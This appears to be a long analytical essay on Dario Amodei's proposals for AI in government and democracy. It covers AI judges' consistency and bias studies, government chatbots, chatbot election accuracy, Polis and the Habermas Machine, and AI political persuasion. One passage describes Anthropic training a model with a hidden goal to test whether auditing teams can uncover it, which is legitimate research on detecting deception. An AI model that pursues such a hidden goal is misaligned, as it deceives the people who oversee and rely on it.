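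Mississippi also shows the limits of this defence. An impartial registrar would have let some people register but would still have rejected others whom the state had denied a decent education. Changing the rules took political action. Protesters forced the issue, and Congress passed the Voting Rights Act, which suspended literacy tests and sent in federal examiners. By 1967 about 60% of eligible Black residents of Mississippi were registered to vote.

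### A match for the state's AI

By June 2026 Amodei had a proposal that would give citizens an active role. He suggests that any person or organisation facing adverse government action, such as a prosecution or a regulatory penalty, should have access to AI "at least as capable as whatever the government is allowed to use" in that action. He thinks lawmakers or courts could base this on existing law, such as the constitutional guarantee of due process or the Sixth Amendment's right to a lawyer.

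The right would go beyond what Americans have now. The Sixth Amendment right to counsel covers only criminal cases, so the government generally doesn't provide a lawyer to people who can't afford one when they face deportation or the loss of a disability benefit. An AI advocate could read the whole file overnight and explain it as many times as the person liked, which would directly address the fear of decisions that nobody can follow.

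Danaher considered a private AI assistant for every citizen about ten years earlier, and gave three reasons why it would not be enough. The big benefits of data analysis go to whoever controls the data. Most people could not build their own assistant and would have to rely on whoever did. And they might simply do as it told them. He points to teams of people and computers at chess, where strong players could be a handicap because they second-guessed the machine. (Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds almost nothing.)

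The objection about data is serious for Amodei, because his right covers only the AI's capability. A tax office knows how it treated thousands of similar returns, while the taxpayer's equally capable AI has only one return. Danaher describes a proposal by Kate Crawford and Jason Schultz that would help. A person singled out by an algorithm would be notified, get a hearing to examine the evidence and the algorithm's logic, and be able to appeal to an impartial judge. Amodei's right would be much stronger combined with these protections.

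Relying on a supplier is awkward too, because only a few companies, including Anthropic, make the best models, and the same company might supply both the agency and the person fighting it. That company would also gain a large new market if governments had to pay for the citizen's AI.

The worry that people will defer to AI seems weaker for legal advice than elsewhere. People already follow their lawyers' advice without mastering the law, and they still decide whether to settle or fight. An AI could leave them that decision and might explain it better than a lawyer does.

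Amodei also doesn't say how many copies of the AI each side could run. An agency that can put ten thousand copies on a case would have a large advantage over a citizen with one, even if their models are equally capable. The right would also extend to organisations, so a bank under investigation could claim it just as a pensioner could, and the bank could probably afford more copies.

In the table's terms, the proposal improves citizens' power to contest decisions. It doesn't directly help them set the agenda or make the law, though contesting a decision can sometimes change the rules. In 1962 Clarence Gideon, a Florida prisoner who had been too poor to hire a trial lawyer, petitioned the Supreme Court. His case led the court to guarantee a lawyer to poor defendants facing serious charges in every state. An AI that could find appeals like his among a million routine ones would give ordinary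 people more influence over the law.

### Who turns public worry into policy?

In the same June essay, Amodei rejects the idea, popular in his industry, that AI needs better marketing. He says people worry because they see that the risks are real, and he calls public concern in response to honest warnings "democratic accountability working as it should".

This is refreshing to hear from someone who sells AI, and Amodei sounded different in 2024, when he was thinking about people who refuse AI's benefits. But people can't hold anyone to account just by worrying. In a democracy, accountability means that voters can punish or replace the people who exercise power over them, and they can't vote Amodei out of Anthropic. Their concern affects him only if legislators or regulators act on it, or if enough customers leave.

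Amodei also takes only some public concerns at face value. He describes public hostility to data centres as largely "a symbol or outlet for broader economic anxieties". That may be true of many people, but others may just not want a data centre next door. They would be justified in voting out a representative who told them they were really anxious about something else.

Amodei says the main challenge is to focus public concern on constructive solutions. Alongside the essay, Anthropic published a legislative proposal on testing AI models and a plan for dealing with job losses, and Amodei promised substantial money to support them. A company that drafts the bill and pays for the campaign has considerable influence over the agenda, even if elected legislators have the final vote.

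Dave Karpf, who has spent years dissecting the manifestos of technology executives, attacks Amodei on this point in a response to his September essay on pacing. Karpf believes Amodei has a conscience and means what he writes, but thinks his commercial ambitions come first, since he was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public. Karpf also thinks that each of Amodei's proposals happens to benefit Anthropic and would be open to revision if it got in the company's way.

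Karpf concentrates on the proposal to place outside evaluators inside AI companies, which Amodei compared to having supervisors work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He asks who would pay the evaluators. He says Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and argues that an evaluator with the same skills, earning a fifth of that at the next desk, would eventually apply for one. He expects something like the relationship between Enron and Arthur Andersen, the auditor that approved the energy company's misleading accounts before it collapsed in 2001.

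Karpf's broader charge, that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself, goes too far. In June Amodei had already asked for compulsory testing by outsiders and for the government to have the power to block dangerous models. Karpf would reply that Amodei favours rules that suit Anthropic, such as making its competitors adopt tests it already runs. Even if those rules are good, voters have had little say in choosing them.

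Karpf prefers an approach he credits to Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency. The commission could enforce existing rules against AI companies much more aggressively and hold them liable for the harm their products do. Presidents appoint its members and Congress writes the laws they enforce, so voters have at least an indirect say in what it does. Neither Karpf nor Amodei proposes asking the public directly how fast AI should advance.

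## Can AI apply the law evenly in courts and public offices?

Citizens who give up some of their say in return for fairer government need to know that it will be fairer. Amodei's hopes for the courts depend on AI applying loosely defined legal standards the same way every time, which researchers can test. Since 2025 several teams have asked language models to decide cases that human judges had already decided, and some courts and government agencies have begun using such models in their dealings with the public.

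### Noise and bias

Courts can be unfair in two ways. Noise is variation between decisions that ought to be the same, as when two burglars with identical records get different sentences because they had different judges. Bias is consistent error in one direction, as when judges give poor defendants longer sentences than rich defendants for the same crime.

A standard formula from statistics separates the two. Suppose everyone knows the right sentence, and call the difference between it and the actual sentence the error. The bias is the average error. The variance, which measures the noise, is the average squared distance of the errors from that average. Then

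mean squared error = bias² + variance

Each error is the bias *b* plus a deviation *d*, so its square is *b*² + 2*bd* + *d*². The middle term averages to zero because the deviations cancel out.

Suppose the right sentence for a burglary is 24 months, and half the defendants live in the west of the city and half in the east. Five judges give 18, 21, 24, 27 and 30 months, regardless of where the defendant lives. A model gives every defendant from the west 24 months and every defendant from the east 30 months.

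| | Judges | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences in the west | 18 to 30 months | Always 24 months |
| Sentences in the east | 18 to 30 months | Always 30 months |
| Bias in the west | 0 | 0 |
| Bias in the east | 0 | 6 months |
| Variance within each side | 18 | 0 |
| Mean squared error in the whole city | 18 | (0 + 36) ÷ 2 = 18 |

The judges and the model are equally inaccurate, but the model always gives the same result for the same case. It gives everyone from the east a long sentence, whereas everyone who comes before the judges runs the same risk of getting one.

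Noise is also the easier fault to fix. Averaging the sentences of three independent judges would cut the variance from 18 to 6, but averaging a thousand runs of the model would change nothing.

The formula is a limited measure of justice. It works only when a case has a right answer, which hard cases may not have, and it counts a prison sentence that is a month too long as no worse than one that is a month too short.

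Amodei is right that human judges are inconsistent. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites research showing that Louisiana judges gave juveniles longer sentences in the week after the state university's football team unexpectedly lost. It also cites a finding that favourable parole rulings become rarer until the judges stop for a meal, though other researchers dispute the explanation. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026), models that fitted one judge's decisions well made many more errors on other judges' cases.

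### A perfect score on a dull case

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026, first posted in January 2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to decide an appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The appeal concerned a senior officer convicted of aiding war crimes in the former Yugoslavia. In half the versions he regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, and in the other half he mocked the tribunal. The versions also differed in whether an earlier ruling favoured upholding or overturning the conviction. In principle, the decision should have depended on that ruling and not on the officer's character.

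The judges did roughly the reverse. They were harder on the unrepentant officer, and the earlier ruling did not measurably shift their decisions in the direction it should have. GPT-4o decided each of the four versions 25 times. It followed the ruling more than the judges did and ignored the officer's character. The gap was largest when the officer was remorseful and the ruling favoured upholding his conviction. GPT-4o upheld it every time, while the judges upheld it 40% of the time.

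GPT-4o was less strict than this suggests. When the earlier ruling favoured overturning the conviction, the model still upheld it about three-quarters of the time. Posner and Saran suspect that it had learned from its training data that most appeals fail, which would itself be a bias.

Law students had behaved much like GPT-4o in the same experiment. Posner and Saran infer from this that the model was a worse judge than the professionals, since nobody would want students as judges. That inference seems weak, because students lack experience in many parts of a judge's job but may still be better than judges at ignoring a defendant's charm.

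Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, then tested a newer model on a more ordinary case. A passenger is badly injured when her friend crashes a car, and a court values her pain and suffering at $750,000. Kansas law caps such damages at $250,000, but Nebraska law has no cap. The judge only has to choose which state's law applies. A court in Wyoming follows a rule and applies the law of the place where the accident happened. A court in South Dakota follows a looser standard and applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which the experimenters took to be the state where the driver and passenger both lived.

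By the experimenters' definition, 61 federal judges followed the law 52% of the time. GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro each followed it in all 200 runs. Six other models scored between 50% and 92%.

GPT-4.1, one of the models that scored 50%, was consistent but not fair. It always chose the law of the state where the two people lived, which was right in every South Dakota run and wrong in every Wyoming run. Random guessing would also have scored about 50%, but it would have given a litigant in Wyoming some chance of having the right law applied.

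The judges may deserve a better score than 52%. South Dakota's standard lists several factors to consider, and Posner and Saran doubt that a judge who weighed them differently made an error. The judges also seem to have disliked the cap, which they applied in 31% of cases when the law called for it in 46%. In 2019, after the experiment, the Kansas Supreme Court struck down the cap as unconstitutional. The judges' apparent bias against the cap was close to the view that court later adopted, and a court staffed by GPT-5 might have taken longer to reach it.

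The judges given Wyoming's plain rule had little room to claim that it was vague. Even so, only a third of them applied the cap when the accident happened in Kansas and the passenger was the more sympathetic party. That group included only a handful of judges.

### Asking again, and asking differently

These perfect scores come from a case where the experimenters could specify the correct answers, but Amodei's argument concerns phrases that good judges disagree about, like "cruel and unusual".

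Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, collected 500 federal appeals in which one judge had dissented. They changed the names, shortened each case to five paragraphs, and put it to each of three models 20 times in identical words, with randomness set to zero. They called a model unstable on a question if its 20 answers did not all favour the same party. Claude 3.5 was unstable on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. A legal expert who compared some of the contradictory answers found no unsound analysis, only different weight given to the same arguments on different runs.

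Human judges also disagreed on these cases, which the researchers chose for that reason. But a judge who disagrees publishes a dissent, which lawyers can cite and a later court may adopt. If a model would have decided the other way on the next run, nobody finds out unless someone runs it again.

In April 2026 Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested newer models on 15 split decisions from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Other AI models wrote the arguments for each side. Their main findings bear directly on Amodei's claim:

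- **Reruns:** When the six large commercial set-ups saw the facts without any arguments, they gave their usual answer 89% to 97% of the time.
- **Order:** Swapping which side's argument came first changed the winner in 11% to 18% of trials for those set-ups, and in up to 58% for the smaller ones.
- **Advocacy:** When the strongest AI advocate faced the weakest, it won about 66% to 79% of cases before the large commercial set-ups, even though each advocate argued for either side at random.
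- **Earlier answers:** One set-up of Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched sides in 11% of trials when it saw the facts and an argument against its original decision. When it also saw the decision itself, it switched in 55%.

A judge should respond to good arguments, so it is healthy for advocacy to have some effect. But an impartial AI judge could still favour whoever has the better AI lawyer, which strengthens the case for Amodei's proposed right to AI as capable as the government's. The effect of order is harder to defend, because no legal system lets the outcome depend on which brief is read first.

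Research on AI graders, which compare or score pieces of text, has similar findings. *JudgeSense* (2026) found that rewording a request lowered agreement on all four tasks across 25 models. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) explains that reruns and rewordings test different kinds of stability, and that a model can improve on one while getting worse on the other. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), typical models of 2026 gave consistent verdicts 96% to 99% of the time on the original questions, but kept the same verdict only about 65% of the time on two of the tests that altered the material.

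Wording also affected GPT-4o in the war crimes case. When Posner and Saran asked it to assess the conviction as a legal scholar instead of deciding the appeal as a judge, the officer's character began to influence its answers.

Current models therefore answer fairly consistently when a question is worded the same way, but less consistently when the wording changes. Amodei's argument depends on consistency across different wordings, because no two litigants describe their problems in the same way. The newest models in these experiments date from around the end of 2025, and later models may be more consistent.

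New versions of a model also create a new kind of inconsistency. Suttle and Lillis had to switch to a later version of Gemini partway through their research because Google had withdrawn the first. A commercial model may be gone within a year, whereas a precedent can last for a century, and people with identical cases might get different answers before and after an update. In *Judges Shouldn’t Rely on AI for the Ordinary Meaning of Text*, Curl, Henderson and colleagues (2025) object more generally that private interests shape these models. If a court relied on one, a company could change how the court reads the law without any vote in the legislature.

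### Biases that models learn from courts

*LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025), the most thorough search for bias, tested 16 models on Chinese criminal cases. It started with 1,100 court documents and changed one detail at a time, such as the defendant's sex or wealth, or whether the court broadcast the trial, to produce 177,100 versions. On average, changing a detail that should not have mattered altered more than 15% of the outcomes. Of the 15 models in the main test, 14 showed more bias than chance would explain.

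The biases resembled those that other researchers had found in real courts. When a defendant's sex made a difference, the models were generally more lenient to women. They usually gave longer sentences to defendants registered as living in the countryside when that registration made a difference.

Hu and colleagues also found more bias in the models whose answers were less random and in those whose sentences were closer to the real courts'. Some of this may be a statistical effect, since a consistent bias is easier to detect when answers vary less. But a model that learns to predict what judges do will also learn their prejudices. Most of the models were small or medium-sized and did not reason step by step before answering, so the figures may overstate the bias of the best current models.

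Reasoning may not fix the problem. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, an older kind of risk-scoring software that American courts use in bail and sentencing decisions, wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk almost twice as often as white ones. *Does Thinking Help Fairness?* (2026) tested three open-weight reasoning models on 5,000 COMPAS records, and then on the same records with the defendant's race changed. It also used records about income and credit, and concluded that reasoning resolved some biases but created more.

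AI can also be biased by things unrelated to the accusation, such as how a person writes. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) found that AI graders changed some verdicts when a text departed from edited standard English. The most robust model changed about 2% of its verdicts for most kinds of departure, but one version of Llama changed 12% for informal writing. A court's choice of model could therefore matter to someone who can't afford a lawyer and writes to the court as they speak.

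*Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) found that LLMs were modestly fairer than people, for example in being less influenced by prestige, but results varied too much between models and between runs for immediate use in court.

Greater agreement can also mean losing reasonable minority views. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three leading models graded essays from the Thai bar exam. Their agreement score was 0.77, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.36 for the human examiners. But where the regulations didn't address an issue and the examiners disagreed, none of 26 models reproduced the minority's reading. If courts replaced a varied bench of judges with copies of a few models, they would reduce random variation in rulings, but they would also lose some dissenting views.

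### Looking for bias inside the model

Amodei hopes that interpretability will expose hidden bias, but the most useful test so far doesn't require understanding how the model works. Hu and colleagues changed one fact in a case, reran it and compared the answers. This is a real advantage of AI, because a judge would remember the first hearing and so can't be properly tested this way.

This method finds only the biases that researchers think to look for. Two of the strongest influences on the sentences the models gave were the level of the court and whether the authorities had detained the defendant or used some other restraint before trial. Few campaigners against discrimination would have looked at these first. A good tool for looking inside a model might reveal such influences without anyone having to guess them.

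A model's own explanation is weak evidence of how it reached a decision. In a lecture reported in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner warned that the reasons a model gives may not be what led to its decision. The same is true of people. None of the judges in the war crimes experiment mentioned sympathy, although it clearly influenced them.

Researchers have had some success reducing bias in fields other than law by changing a model's internal activity. In 2025 Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks had models screen job applicants and found that interview rates differed by up to 12% according to race or sex, though the models' written reasoning showed no sign of this. They located the patterns of internal activity that tracked race and sex, removed them, and reduced the gap to below 2.5%. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in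 Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) proposes a related technique and measures fairness by how much the model's predictions change when someone alters the protected trait.

In both cases the researchers already knew which trait worried them. In 2025, Anthropic tried something closer to what a court would need. It trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and challenged four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. This is encouraging, but Anthropic had planted a single odd goal, whereas a bias absorbed from a million judgments might be spread through the whole model. Defendants would also need someone with the same access as the successful teams, which a company selling AI to courts may not want to give.

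### Judges who already use AI

Although these questions remain unsettled, the University of Chicago Law School reports surveys in which a majority of federal judges said they used AI in some way. One appeals judge asked a model whether fitting a trampoline into the ground counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. He disclosed this and found the answer helpful, although the outcome of the case did not depend on it. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) concludes that training on vast amounts of text is not enough to prepare a model for such questions. In The Verge's *All rise for JudgeGPT* (2026), Daniel Ho of Stanford likewise calls it a mistake to treat a chatbot as a way to look up American English, because companies tune the answers.

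*AI-Judicial Simulation* (Akdemir, Lim and colleagues, 2026) examines a bigger step, in which AI helps write the judgment while the judge keeps control of the decision and responsibility for it. Cases from 2025 show that judges can lose that control. Two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings containing false quotations and other errors, and later told the Senate that their staff had used AI. In Georgia, an appeals court threw out a divorce order because the trial judge had relied on cases that did not exist, apparently taken from a lawyer's draft.

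Lawyers noticed those errors because they had a reason to check. People without lawyers often can't check for errors, though they might have the most to gain from a cheap, quick court. Accuracy is still a problem even for good models. In *Magis-Bench* (2026), which uses recent Brazilian exams for prospective judges, the best of 23 models scored less than 70%.

Private arbitration may adopt AI faster, because both sides can agree in advance to use it. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes argued entirely in writing. A human arbitrator reviews the AI's draft and signs the award. These disputes are a sensible place to begin, since the parties are usually businesses and the same questions recur. But arbitration is usually closed to the public, so outsiders may find it hard to check whether similar cases get similar results.

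China has gone further in its public courts. For years its judges have had software that finds similar cases and can warn them when a proposed sentence departs from the norm. Since 2024, a court in Shenzhen has also used a language model to help draft judgments. The Supreme People's Court says that AI may assist judges but must not decide cases.

These tools are meant to reduce the noise that concerns Amodei, and someone accused of an ordinary theft may well benefit. They also make it easier for superiors to see which judges depart from the usual rulings. Chinese prosecutors often charge government critics with "picking quarrels and provoking trouble", a phrase at least as vague as "cruel and unusual". An AI that applied this charge identically to every critic would meet Amodei's description of repeatable judgement, but the critics would still go to prison.

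### Help from the government's chatbot

There is less evidence on public services, although they are probably the more promising use. In October 2023, New York City launched the MyCity chatbot to help business owners follow the city's rules. Journalists who tested it in March 2024 found it saying that landlords could refuse tenants with housing vouchers and that employers could take a share of workers' tips, both of which are illegal. The city kept the chatbot online with stronger warnings, and in January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, said he would shut it down.

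Those two mistakes favoured the person asking over tenants and workers who were not part of the conversation. Amodei's assistant for claimants might make the same kind of mistake if it is too agreeable.

A wrong answer can also be expensive for the person who trusted it. In 1990 the US Supreme Court ruled against Charles Richmond, a retired Navy welder who lost six months of disability payments after an official gave him outdated advice about how much he could earn. The court held that bad advice could not entitle him to money that the law did not allow. An American who relied on wrong advice from a government chatbot would probably be in the same position, unless Congress changed the rule.

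Governments have become more ambitious with chatbots since MyCity. In an early British trial of a chatbot for GOV.UK, the government's website, nearly 70% of users found the answers useful, but officials judged them not accurate enough for a site that people rely on. In January 2026 the British government chose Anthropic to build an assistant for the site, starting with help for jobseekers, so Amodei's company now has a direct stake in this part of his vision. Ukraine's assistant, introduced in September 2025, can explain forms and can also issue an income certificate within the chat, without the user having to fill in a form.

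Albania made the strongest claim in September 2025, when its prime minister named an AI system, Diella, as a minister and promised that it would free public contracts from corruption. That December, prosecutors had the head of the agency that developed Diella placed under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders. Even if a program could not be corrupted, its decisions would still depend on what information officials gave it.

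None of this shows how many more people would receive what the law already grants them, and the best guide may be an experiment without AI. Amy Finkelstein and Matthew Notowidigdo studied about 30,000 older people in Pennsylvania who probably qualified for food stamps but did not receive them. Within nine months, 6% of those who were not contacted had enrolled, compared with 11% of those who received information and 18% of those who were also offered help applying. AI could reach everyone with similar help if that help cost almost nothing. But more than four-fifths of the people offered help in the experiment did not enrol, so Amodei may be expecting too much from removing confusion alone.

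Consistency can do harm in public offices too. From the mid-2010s, an Australian system called Robodebt compared welfare claims with tax records and assumed that people had earned the same amount every fortnight of the year. Many had not, and the government demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people who often did not owe it. The system used simple arithmetic rather than AI, and it repeated the same error until courts and campaigners forced the government to stop.

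### A trial that would settle the question

American disability appeals would be a good test of whether AI makes the law more impartial. Social Security Administration judges decide hundreds of thousands of these appeals a year, and offices assign cases roughly in rotation. Some judges have granted fewer than a fifth of claims and others more than four-fifths, far more variation than chance differences in their cases could explain.

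The agency could give a random half of its judges an AI system that drafts a recommendation, and let the others work as usual. It would then compare how much grant rates varied among the judges in each group. Both groups would also decide pairs of old files that differed only in the claimant's race, address or style of writing. A panel of experienced judges would decide a sample of the cases again, without knowing which decisions had involved AI.

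AI would have made the law more impartial if the judges who used it varied less than the other judges, treated the paired files at least as equally, and agreed with the panel at least as often. If they varied less but the gaps between their decisions on paired files grew, the agency would have reduced noise but increased bias, like the city in the example. The agency would need to repeat the tests whenever the supplier changed the model.

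Stanford University's AI institute, Stanford HAI, describes a proposal for independent public tests of legal AI, perhaps by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which already tests facial recognition. Such a body could run the paired files without trusting the company that sold the model. Judges' offices already use the kind of AI it would test, but no court appears to have published a test on this scale.

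## Does AI help citizens learn and agree?

Even impartial courts and benefits offices would only apply rules that others had made. Amodei also hopes that AI will inform citizens and help them find common ground, and researchers have tested both ideas on thousands of people. But well-informed citizens who agree govern themselves only if their agreement changes a law, a budget or some other decision, and there is much less evidence on whether it does.

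### What people learn from chatbots

In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) tested whether chatbots leave people better informed. Most of the team work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies AI's risks, and one works at Anthropic. They asked 1,147 people in Britain how far they agreed with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. Each person then researched two of the four topics, using either a chatbot or a search engine, and rated the statements again.

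Both groups came to believe the true statements slightly more and the false ones slightly less. On a seven-point scale, belief in the false statements fell by 0.18 points among chatbot users and 0.10 points among search users, and the researchers found no real difference between the two methods. The chatbot users finished in about 18 minutes, compared with 20 for the search users. In follow-up trials with another 1,711 people, instructing GPT-4o to flatter people's existing views or to argue for one side made no difference.

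This is reassuring for anyone who feared that chatbots would misinform voters. It gives weaker support to Amodei's vision, because people already had search engines and AI saved them only a couple of minutes. The researchers also chose the topics and paid people to look into them, whereas someone with no interest in criminal justice is unlikely to ask a chatbot about it.

Surveys disagree about how many people ask chatbots about elections, probably because they counted different things. Luettgau and colleagues estimate that up to 13% of eligible British voters used a chatbot for political information relevant to their choice in the 2024 election. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which 8% of adults had asked a chatbot for information about the American midterm elections of November 2026. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul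 and Duncan, 2026) mentions another survey in which the figure was two in five.

When people bring politics to a chatbot, they mostly want practical help. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 89.5% of users' political messages were for looking things up, writing or processing documents, and much of this was paperwork for public institutions. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* (2026) found that Americans asked Claude for information rather than recommendations, and asked more often near elections. These uses are closer to Amodei's idea of an AI that helps people claim government benefits and services than to his hope that AI will improve public debate.

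### Wrong answers about voting

Getting an election date wrong harms a voter more than having a vague grasp of climate policy. Before the 2026 midterms, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven AI services with questions taken from Google's autocomplete suggestions. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports that 13.9% of the October answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date. In 5.9% of cases, the answer could have led someone to miss a deadline, turn up on the wrong day or skip a required step.

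Amodei's own product, Claude, did worst, giving wrong or outdated answers to the voting questions one time in three, compared with one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic told NPR in November that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it got comparable results on Claude's website. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

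Chatbots did better in other tests. The States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* found factual errors in 6.9% of Google AI's answers and 8.2% of ChatGPT's in late 2025, and none in a second round in early 2026, though the answers often left out information voters needed. Bode and Groome describe an audit by Kevin Greene of Princeton in which most answers about when, where and how to vote were 92 to 95% accurate, with lower accuracy in Spanish.

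How well AI helps citizens learn seems to depend largely on how local the question is. Schaul and Duncan of the Washington Post had six chatbots write more than 3,000 voter guides for addresses in every American county. The guides left out the voter's congressional district 48% of the time, and when they gave one, it was wrong 22% of the time. ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that did not exist. Amazon responded by stopping its assistant from writing voter guides, while OpenAI and Anthropic pointed to a partnership with Democracy Works, which supplies official voting information.

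Some of these errors came from websites that other people had made with AI. ChatGPT put a Georgia county in the wrong district because it relied on a site run by, in the owner's words, "just a guy with a laptop". Fabricated data can spread the same way. A polling firm called Wedgewood admitted in October 2026 that it had invented most of its results, and Innovating for the Public Good's *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (2026) found the firm's numbers in AI answers about 15 races. (News organisations' polling averages had included them too.)

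None of these tests compared the chatbots with what voters would otherwise have used. A 14% error rate is alarming compared with an official election website, but perhaps not compared with a neighbour's memory. The errors also look fixable, since states publish the correct answers. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) calls AI "a positive force for the democratic process" if it answers such questions accurately and impartially. Claude did not meet the accuracy condition in October.

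### How Polis looks for agreement

Information can't settle a dispute between people who want different things, but Polis, the Computational Democracy Project's tool, may find proposals that both sides already support. Participants can agree or disagree with one another's statements, or pass, but they can't reply, so there are no threads in which to quarrel. The software then works roughly as follows:

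1. It makes a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement, and enters 1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass.
2. It finds the directions in which people's votes differ most and uses them to draw a map, on which people who vote alike are close together. Statisticians call this principal component analysis.
3. It divides the people on the map into a few groups.
4. It looks for statements that every group supports.

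To score a statement, Polis estimates the share *p* of each group that agrees with it, and multiplies the shares. With *k* groups, the score is

*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₖ

Suppose a debate about how a city should regulate holiday lets splits 1,000 people into a group of 800 and a group of 200.

| Statement | Agree in the large group | Agree in the small group | Agree overall | Polis score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
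| Ban holiday lets | 95% | 10% | 78% | 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095 |
| Make owners register | 75% | 70% | 74% | 0.75 × 0.70 = 0.525 |

An ordinary poll would rank the ban first, but Polis ranks registration well above it. A minority gets something like a veto over what counts as common ground if it is large and distinctive enough to form a group. Ten wheelchair users among the thousand would probably be spread across both groups, and their objections would barely affect the score.

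The method also rewards bland statements. "Holiday lets should be safe" would score close to 1 but give the council no useful information. The score also depends on votes people have already cast, so Polis can find a compromise only if somebody has submitted it.

### The Habermas Machine

A language model can write the compromise itself. Tessler and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested a system from Google DeepMind called the Habermas Machine. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who held that decisions are legitimate if they could win agreement in free and reasoned discussion. It works with small groups:

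1. Each member privately writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts a number of statements that the whole group might endorse.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts. The system combines these predicted rankings as if the members had voted, and shows them the winner.
4. The members write criticisms of it.
5. The system drafts and ranks new statements in the light of the criticisms, and the members judge the result.

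The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. For comparison, human mediators read the same opinions and wrote their own statements. Participants preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time and, Tessler and colleagues report, rated the AI's statements as clearer, more informative and less biased. Afterwards, agreement within the groups was about eight percentage points higher on average. Groups whose members only read one another's opinions did not converge in this way. The revised statements also gave dissenters more weight than their share of the group, according to an analysis of the text.

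This is evidence for Amodei's hope, but 56% is a narrow majority, and the human mediators were members of the public rather than professionals. A trained mediator who could ask questions might have done better. The convergence also doesn't show whether people changed their minds because of good arguments or just fluent wording.

Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* accepts the statistics but argues that AI should support the human relationships that democratic participation depends on. In the experiments, members sent their opinions to a machine and never had to answer one another, even though the machine is named after Habermas, who thought citizens should reason with one another. A shopkeeper who hears a neighbour explain why she wants a bus lane may trust her a little more in the next dispute, even if he still opposes the lane.

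AI can also help people who do talk to one another. In 2023, Lisa Argyle and colleagues had 1,574 Americans discuss gun control in pairs online, and in some pairs an AI suggested more polite or more understanding ways to phrase a message. The partners of people who got these suggestions thought the conversation went better and were more willing to respect the other side, but views on guns didn't change much. The result counts as a success if the aim is tolerable disagreement rather than agreement.

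*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, notes that there has been much speculation but little empirical work on how well language models do these jobs. Five strangers endorsing a statement online is also very different from a union and an employer reaching a settlement, because the union must answer to its members and both sides have something to lose.

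### A constitution with public input

Anthropic has tried asking the public how its AI model, Claude, should behave. It trains Claude partly on a "constitution", a set of written principles that the model uses to criticise and revise its answers. In 2023 the company worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that develops ways for the public to help steer technology, to draw up an alternative constitution. About 1,000 Americans used Polis to propose rules and vote on them.

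According to *C3AI* (2025), the researchers then chose statements based on the votes, grouped them, rewrote them by hand as principles, and trained a model on the result. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) compared this model with one trained on Anthropic's own principles. The two were about equally good at language and mathematics, and the public's model showed less bias on a standard test of social stereotypes. The two constitutions shared roughly half their ideas, but the public's put more emphasis on balanced information and on accessibility for disabled people.

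*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) takes the result as a sign that a more democratic way of shaping AI is possible, but warns that the process amounts to a kind of majority rule. The Polis score reduces this problem by requiring each principle to have support from both of the groups the software found. As a result, the constitution also left out the questions on which the groups disagreed, such as whether AI should put individual liberty ahead of the common good, and someone at Anthropic still had to settle them.

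Anthropic adopted very little of it. When the company released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from this research, on respect for disability rights. In January 2026 it replaced its list of principles with a much longer document that its own staff wrote with comments from outside experts. The experiment shows that a company can train a good model on rules the public helped to write, but the participants had no way to make Anthropic use those rules.

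### The same skill turned to persuasion

The Habermas Machine generates several drafts and picks the one people are most likely to endorse. A persuader can use nearly the same method to pick the reply most likely to change someone's mind. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) used this method in part of the largest study of AI persuasion so far, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science*. They had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 models that argued for a set position on one of 707 political issues.

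The conversations moved opinion by an average of 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. About two-fifths of the effect remained a month after people talked to GPT-4o. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than a point. Claims presented as facts mattered much more. Models told to use facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models simply told to persuade.

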